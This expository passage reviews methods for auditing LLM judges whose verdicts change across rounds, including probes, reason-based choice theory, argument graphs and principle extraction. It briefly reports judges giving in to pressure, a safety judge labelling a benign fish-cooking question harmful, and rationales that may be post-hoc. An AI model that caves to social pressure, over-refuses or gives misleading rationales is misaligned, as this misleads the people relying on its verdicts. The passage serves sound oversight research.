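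The procedure is untested on judges that change their verdicts between rounds. Mukherjee and Sitaram studied real grading tasks but did not follow judges across rounds. Ni and Zou followed one model, Qwen3.5-4B, through three rounds of pressure, and its premise reading fell from 0.86 to 0.54 in cases where it gave in every time. However, their questions were factual and had a single hidden step, whereas a grading verdict may depend on several criteria. No published study appears to combine grading with activations from successive rounds. For example, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) probes judges of code but reads their activations within a single judging pass.

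Outside auditors also need open weights for most of these tests, but many widely used judges are closed. The developer of a closed model can run the tests itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or give an auditor the necessary access.

Internal readings should not replace the recorded votes, even with full access. In the first debate round of Ni and Zou's unscripted debates, the most common stated answer was right 76% of the time for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 71% for the most common answer from the lens. The stated answers were also at least as accurate for the other three models.

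## Can the reasons behind a series of verdicts be reconstructed?

An auditor who cannot inspect a judge's internals can still infer possible reasons from its verdicts. A reconstruction is a small set of considerations, each with a weight, that would produce the verdicts the judge gave in a round. The auditor makes one for each round and compares them. If completeness and brevity account for the verdicts in round 1, but those in round 2 can be explained only if citing sources also counted, the verdicts may have changed because the judge started giving weight to citations. The judge's rationales can suggest considerations to try, but the auditor has to check each one against the verdicts.

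### Explaining a preference by what matters at the moment

The idea comes from theories of human choice. Economists usually take a person's preferences as given and ask what follows from them. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) instead derives preferences from the properties that currently matter to the person and a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of those properties. The person prefers x to y if x's combination of relevant properties ranks above y's.

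Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give the example of someone choosing a cake. This person ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. When both properties matter, the person prefers a healthy, unsweetened cake to a sweet, unhealthy one. When only sweetness matters, the preference reverses, although the ranking of combinations hasn't changed.

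The theory has two axioms. If two options have the same relevant properties, the person is indifferent between them. And if a new property starts to matter but neither option has it, the person's preference between them stays the same. For example, someone who starts to care about wine should not change their preference between two dinners without wine. Dietrich and List proved that, under a condition on which sets of properties can matter together, a single weighing relation can account for all of a person's preferences if and only if both axioms hold.

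In this theory, preferences change when different properties come to matter, while the weighing relation stays fixed. Dietrich and List contrast this with earlier work by de Jongh and Liu, where preferences change only if the order of priorities changes. An auditor should consider both possibilities. Retraining a judge, for instance, could easily change how much weight it gives to a property that already mattered.

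### Four accounts of the same flip

Suppose a judge prefers answer A in round 1 and answer B in round 2. Answer A is complete. Answer B is incomplete, but it is concise and cites sources. To keep the example simple, each property that matters adds a fixed number of points. At least four accounts fit both verdicts:

| Account of the change | What counts in round 1 | A : B | What counts in round 2 | A : B |
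|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources began to matter | Complete 3, concise 2 | 3 : 2 | Complete 3, concise 2, sources 2 | 3 : 4 |
| Conciseness began to matter | Complete 3, sources 2 | 3 : 2 | Complete 3, concise 2, sources 2 | 3 : 4 |
| Completeness stopped mattering | Complete 5, concise 2, sources 2 | 5 : 4 | Concise 2, sources 2 | 0 : 4 |
| Completeness counted for less | Complete 5, concise 2, sources 2 | 5 : 4 | Complete 3, concise 2, sources 2 | 3 : 4 |

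Only the last account involves a change in a weight, so it falls outside Dietrich and List's theory. The auditor cannot tell from the two recorded verdicts which account is right, but the accounts lead to different predictions about edited answers. The next table shows which answer the judge should prefer under each account if the auditor recreates a round's conditions and replaces one of the answers.

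| Test | Sources began to matter | Conciseness began to matter | Completeness stopped mattering | Completeness counted for less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, B against a copy without sources | No preference | B | B | B |
| Round 1, B against a wordier copy | B | No preference | B | B |
| Round 2, A against an incomplete copy | A | A | No preference | A |

Together, the three tests distinguish all four accounts. A judge with no preference should choose each answer about half the time over many runs in both orders. The edits risk making unintended changes, as do the attribute tests on reward models.

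### Following the majority or looking at different things

A reconstruction could account for the other judges' votes in two ways. The votes might draw the judge's attention to different features of the answers, such as tone instead of accuracy. Or the judge might treat "most reviewers chose this answer" as a point in the answer's favour. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, call the first pattern context-variance and the second context-relatedness.

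The same recorded choices often fit more than one explanation. In a hypothetical example from Dietrich and List, Coco takes any piece of fruit when there is no chocolate on offer, but takes the largest piece when there is. Perhaps the smell of chocolate makes size matter to him. Or perhaps he always considers both size and the presence of chocolate, but ranks the combinations so that size counts only when chocolate is present. Both accounts fit all his choices. Dietrich and List proved that any account in which different properties matter in different contexts has an equivalent in which the same properties matter throughout, provided that these can include features of the context.

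They suggest several ways to choose between accounts that fit equally well. One is to include only properties that make an observable difference to the choices. Another is to prefer accounts that use few properties and keep them the same across contexts, although these two aims can conflict. A third is to use other evidence, such as verbal reports or brain measurements. For an AI judge, the closest equivalents are its rationales and activations, neither of which is conclusive.

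### Argument graphs

A weighted argument graph can show how one consideration undermines another, which a list of weighted properties cannot. Each argument in the graph has a base strength, arrows show which arguments support or attack which others, and a rule calculates every argument's final strength. For example, if a judge prefers answer A because it cites a source, the objection that the source does not exist matters because it removes the support that the source gave.

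One such rule, DF-QuAD, uses strengths from 0 to 1. It first calculates the balance of support and attack:

balance = product of (1 − strength) over all attacks − product of (1 − strength) over all supports

If the balance is positive, the final strength is base + (1 − base) × balance. If it is negative, the final strength is base + base × balance.

Suppose the case for answer A has a base strength of 0.5, one support of 0.6 and one attack of 0.4. The balance is (1 − 0.4) − (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. Answer B has a strength of 0.50, so A wins. In round 2, someone adds a second attack on A, with a strength of 0.7. The balance is now 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.22, and A falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.39, below B. Removing the second attack returns A to 0.60 and puts it back above B.

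This result depends on the strengths someone assigned to the arguments. The objection puts A behind B only if its strength is above about 0.33. At 0.3, A stays narrowly ahead at 0.51. The result also depends on the rule for combining strengths. The quadratic energy model, which adds strengths instead of multiplying them, also puts A ahead before the objection, but an objection of 0.3 lowers A to 0.495, just below B. An auditor should therefore check whether an explanation still holds under reasonable changes to both the strengths and the rule.

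### Explaining a change in the graph

Often several arguments change between rounds. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, define three kinds of explanation for a new ranking:

- A sufficient explanation is a set of changes that would alter the ranking even if nothing else had changed.
- A counterfactual explanation is a sufficient set whose reversal would also restore the old ranking while the other changes stay in place.
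- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of changes of which at least one must happen for the ranking to change.

In the paper's example, a trader decides whether to buy or sell. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rule adds supports and subtracts attacks. A market condition supports buying and counts against selling, but selling leads by 4 to 2. Then the market condition becomes stronger, a new objection to selling appears, and a new side argument weakens the market condition while strengthening the objection. Buying now leads by 2 to 0. The table shows the result of each combination of these three changes.

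| Changes | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Market condition | 3 | 3 |
| Objection | 2 | 1 |
| Side argument | 1 | 5 |
| Market condition and objection | 3 | 0 |
| Market condition and side argument | 2 | 4 |
| Objection and side argument | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 0 |

Kampik and colleagues count a tie as a change because selling no longer leads, so the objection and the stronger market condition are each sufficient. Only the objection is a counterfactual explanation, because undoing it puts selling back in the lead, while undoing the change in the market condition produces a tie. The necessary explanation consists of both, since selling keeps its lead unless at least one of them changes. Undoing one change at a time would therefore reveal the objection but miss the market condition, just as such replays can miss redundant messages.

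The paper proves general properties of these explanations and provides software that finds the explanations, but it uses only simple invented examples. To apply the method to a judge, an auditor would have to draw the graph, perhaps from the judge's rationales, and assign the strengths. The method would then explain why the ranking in the graph changed, but that explains the judge's change of verdict only if the graph also predicts how the judge behaves.

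### Extracting principles from many verdicts

With hundreds of verdicts, an auditor can have a language model propose the considerations behind them. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, reverses a training method that gives a model written principles to follow. It starts from recorded preferences and looks for principles that would explain them. A language model proposes reasons for individual choices, the software groups similar reasons, and a vote selects a short list. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) points out that some of the proposed principles are too specific and can misrepresent the group of reasons they stand for, and that the method has to draft many principles to give stable results.

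Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested how well such lists predict choices that the method has not seen. They used three collections of people's preferences between chatbot answers, so the results concern human choices rather than AI judges' verdicts. For each collection, they selected 30 principles and had a language model apply them to new pairs of answers in two ways. The model either read the whole list and chose an answer, or cast a separate vote for each principle, with the majority deciding. They also tested an improved method, ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples where they fail.

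| | Original method | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Right when a model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Right by majority of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The two ways choose the same answer | 73.4% | 78.4% |

These figures are averages over three datasets and six models. Guessing would be right half the time, so the principles include some of what decided the choices but leave out much of it. Some errors may also come from inconsistency in people's preferences, which no list of principles could predict.

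The same list of principles can also lead to different verdicts, because it does not specify what to do when principles conflict, such as when a model must choose between accuracy and brevity. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should evaluate a list together with the procedure that applies it. Models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated judgments by one model.

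Different lists can predict the choices equally well, so an auditor who extracts one list from round 1 and another from round 2 may get different lists even if the judge's standards did not change. Extracting two lists from the same round would show how much difference to expect from the method alone.

A safer approach is to apply one fixed list of principles to both rounds. Suppose the principle "prefer the answer that cites sources" applies to 80 of 200 items, and the judge's verdicts agree with it on 44 of those 80 (55%) in round 1 and 60 (75%) in round 2. The rise suggests that citing sources had more influence on the verdicts in round 2, which the auditor can check with attribute tests.

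### Rules with exceptions

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extract rules from models that judge whether a text is harmful, and these rules include the considerations against a verdict. In one example, a user asked how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, and the judge called the request harmful. According to the extracted explanation, it did so because of the mention of cutting off heads and the distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the genuine question.

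The method uses a separate language model to propose reasons for each possible verdict, and an established technique called LIME to estimate which words in the text influenced the judge. A language model then discards any reason that those words do not support, and other software merges the explanations of many verdicts into general rules. The method therefore checks the reasons against words the judge responded to, but a reason can match an influential word and still be wrong about why that word mattered.

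The rules matched 71% to 98% of the decisions made by the safety model Granite Guardian, depending on the dataset. For another safety model, Llama Guard, they matched 97% on HarmBench but only 57% on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. The high scores may be weak evidence that the rules are good. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a rule that called everything harmful would probably also do well there. On four datasets, a simpler method based on individual words matched Llama Guard's decisions more often than the rules did.

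### When the parts do not add up to the verdict

Reconstruction usually assumes that a judge applies each rule the same way regardless of which other rules it sees. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that this is often false. They gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The judges checked each rule separately and also gave one overall verdict on all 57 together. Breaking any rule should count as breaking the whole set.

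In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was given all the rules.

Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings. For nearly all of these rules, judges were more lenient when they saw the full set. The overall verdict conflicted with the separate checks in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when there were two rules and 40% to 80% when there were 57.

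Part of that increase could come from ordinary errors. If each check wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false report in 44% of conversations. But such errors would not explain why judges treated individual rules more leniently when they saw all the rules together. When judges had to list a verdict on every rule before giving an overall verdict, the two almost always agreed, which suggests that the difference came from how they read the individual rules rather than from mistakes in combining their findings.

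This makes reconstruction harder than in Dietrich and List's theory, where a cake is either sweet or not and only the importance of sweetness varies. An AI judge's decision about whether an answer breaks a rule can depend on which other rules are in the prompt. An auditor who scores each criterion separately and then fits weights may therefore fail to reproduce the judge's overall verdict. A verdict could also flip just because one round used the whole list of criteria and another used one criterion at a time.

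Asking a judge to go through the rules one by one can affect its verdict, so it is not a neutral way to find out how the judge decides. Compared with asking only for a verdict, it made the overall verdict more consistent with the separate checks for some judges and less consistent for others. Liao and colleagues got better results by training Gemma-4-31B to make its overall verdict follow its separate checks, which lowered the rate of conflict between them from 71% to 38% on new conversations. They point out that training the separate checks to follow the overall verdict would have been equally valid. The greater consistency therefore doesn't show whether the overall verdict or the separate checks were right.

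Using software to revise the rules and remove ambiguity also helped. The two best versions added explicit priorities and exceptions. They resolved the conflict in 18% and 21% of conversations while creating a new conflict in 4%. Explicit priorities also make a verdict easier to reconstruct, because the auditor doesn't have to guess which rule should prevail.

### Explanation or rationalization?

A reconstruction can fit every recorded verdict and still be a rationalization, because an auditor with enough properties to choose from can fit any series of verdicts. Dietrich and List describe an extreme case, a property that belongs to only one option in one context. An auditor could attribute the judge's choice of B in round 2 to the property "being answer B in round 2". The same kind of account would fit any other verdict, so it doesn't explain why the judge chose B.

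Dietrich and List reply that a theory of this kind becomes testable once the researcher fixes a reasonable list of properties in advance. They also expect an account to keep working in new situations if it identifies the agent's real reasons, but not if it fits by coincidence. An auditor can therefore fit the reconstruction to some of the verdicts and write down its predictions for later rounds and edited answers before running the judge.

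Predicting the verdict on a new pair with exactly the same properties as an old one requires only that the judge keep responding to those properties in the same way. Predicting a verdict in a new context is riskier and more informative, because a feature of that context could change which properties matter. Dietrich and List show that such predictions are accurate if the same reasons carry over and no new feature has this effect. For example, if an auditor has never observed the judge under a unanimous majority, its behaviour with split votes may be a poor guide to what it would do under one.

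The predictions also need a baseline. If 10 of 100 verdicts change between rounds 2 and 3, an auditor who predicts no changes will be right 90% of the time, so 88% accuracy is not enough to show that a reconstruction explains the changes. It has to predict which verdicts change. Noise also limits accuracy. If a judge gives its usual verdict in 95% of runs, no reconstruction can be expected to predict more than about 95% of its individual verdicts.

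A reconstruction can predict a judge's verdicts even if the judge never went through the reconstructed steps. Coco's choices fit two accounts of what he cares about, and both would predict his next choice from the same kind of fruit basket. This uncertainty is acceptable in many audits, such as those that only need to predict reliably which disputed verdicts will change again. Someone who wants to claim that the judge treated the majority vote as a reason needs further evidence.

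### Judges that decide by explicit criteria

Developers can make reconstruction easier by building a judge whose verdict follows from recorded steps. For example, a model can vote on each principle and a simple rule can combine the votes, as in Clifford and colleagues' experiment. If the verdict changes, the auditor can see which votes changed. Suppose 16 principles favour A and 14 favour B in round 1. If two of the votes for A switch to B in round 2, B wins 16 to 14, and those two switches fully explain the new verdict.

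This transparent design was right 64.6% of the time with the improved principles, less than one percentage point below a model that read the whole list and produced the verdict directly. The gap was almost four points with the original principles. Transparency may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly if the principles are good enough, although neither design predicted the preferences very well.

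The design is transparent only in how it combines the votes. A language model still produces each vote, which may change because of noise, the wording of the principle or a social signal. When a vote changes, the auditor knows which principle to investigate, but not why the model applied it differently.

More explicit reasoning also uses more computation. Checking 57 rules separately takes 57 calls to the judge for every conversation, which Liao and colleagues list among the limits of their measure. In the courtroom design of Harrasse and colleagues, advocates argue for each answer before a jury votes. This needs less computation than the separate checks, but still several times as much as one judge. The table compares the one-round and multi-round versions with a single judge on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human verdicts. All used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model.

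| Design | Agreement with people | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 850 |
| One round of arguments | 85.1% | 3,050 |
| Several rounds of arguments | 86.3% | 4,650 |

Most of the gain came from adding jurors. Going from one juror to five raised agreement from 72.5% to 81.3%, and giving the jurors different personas, such as an ethics professor or a business owner, raised it to 85.1%. A single juror without a persona did no better than an ordinary judge, so the explicit arguments do not seem to have improved accuracy by themselves.

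The arguments left a fuller record. Of 500 sampled rationales, 94% cited the debate, for example by naming an advocate's argument. An auditor could test whether such an argument mattered by rerunning the juror's vote without it.
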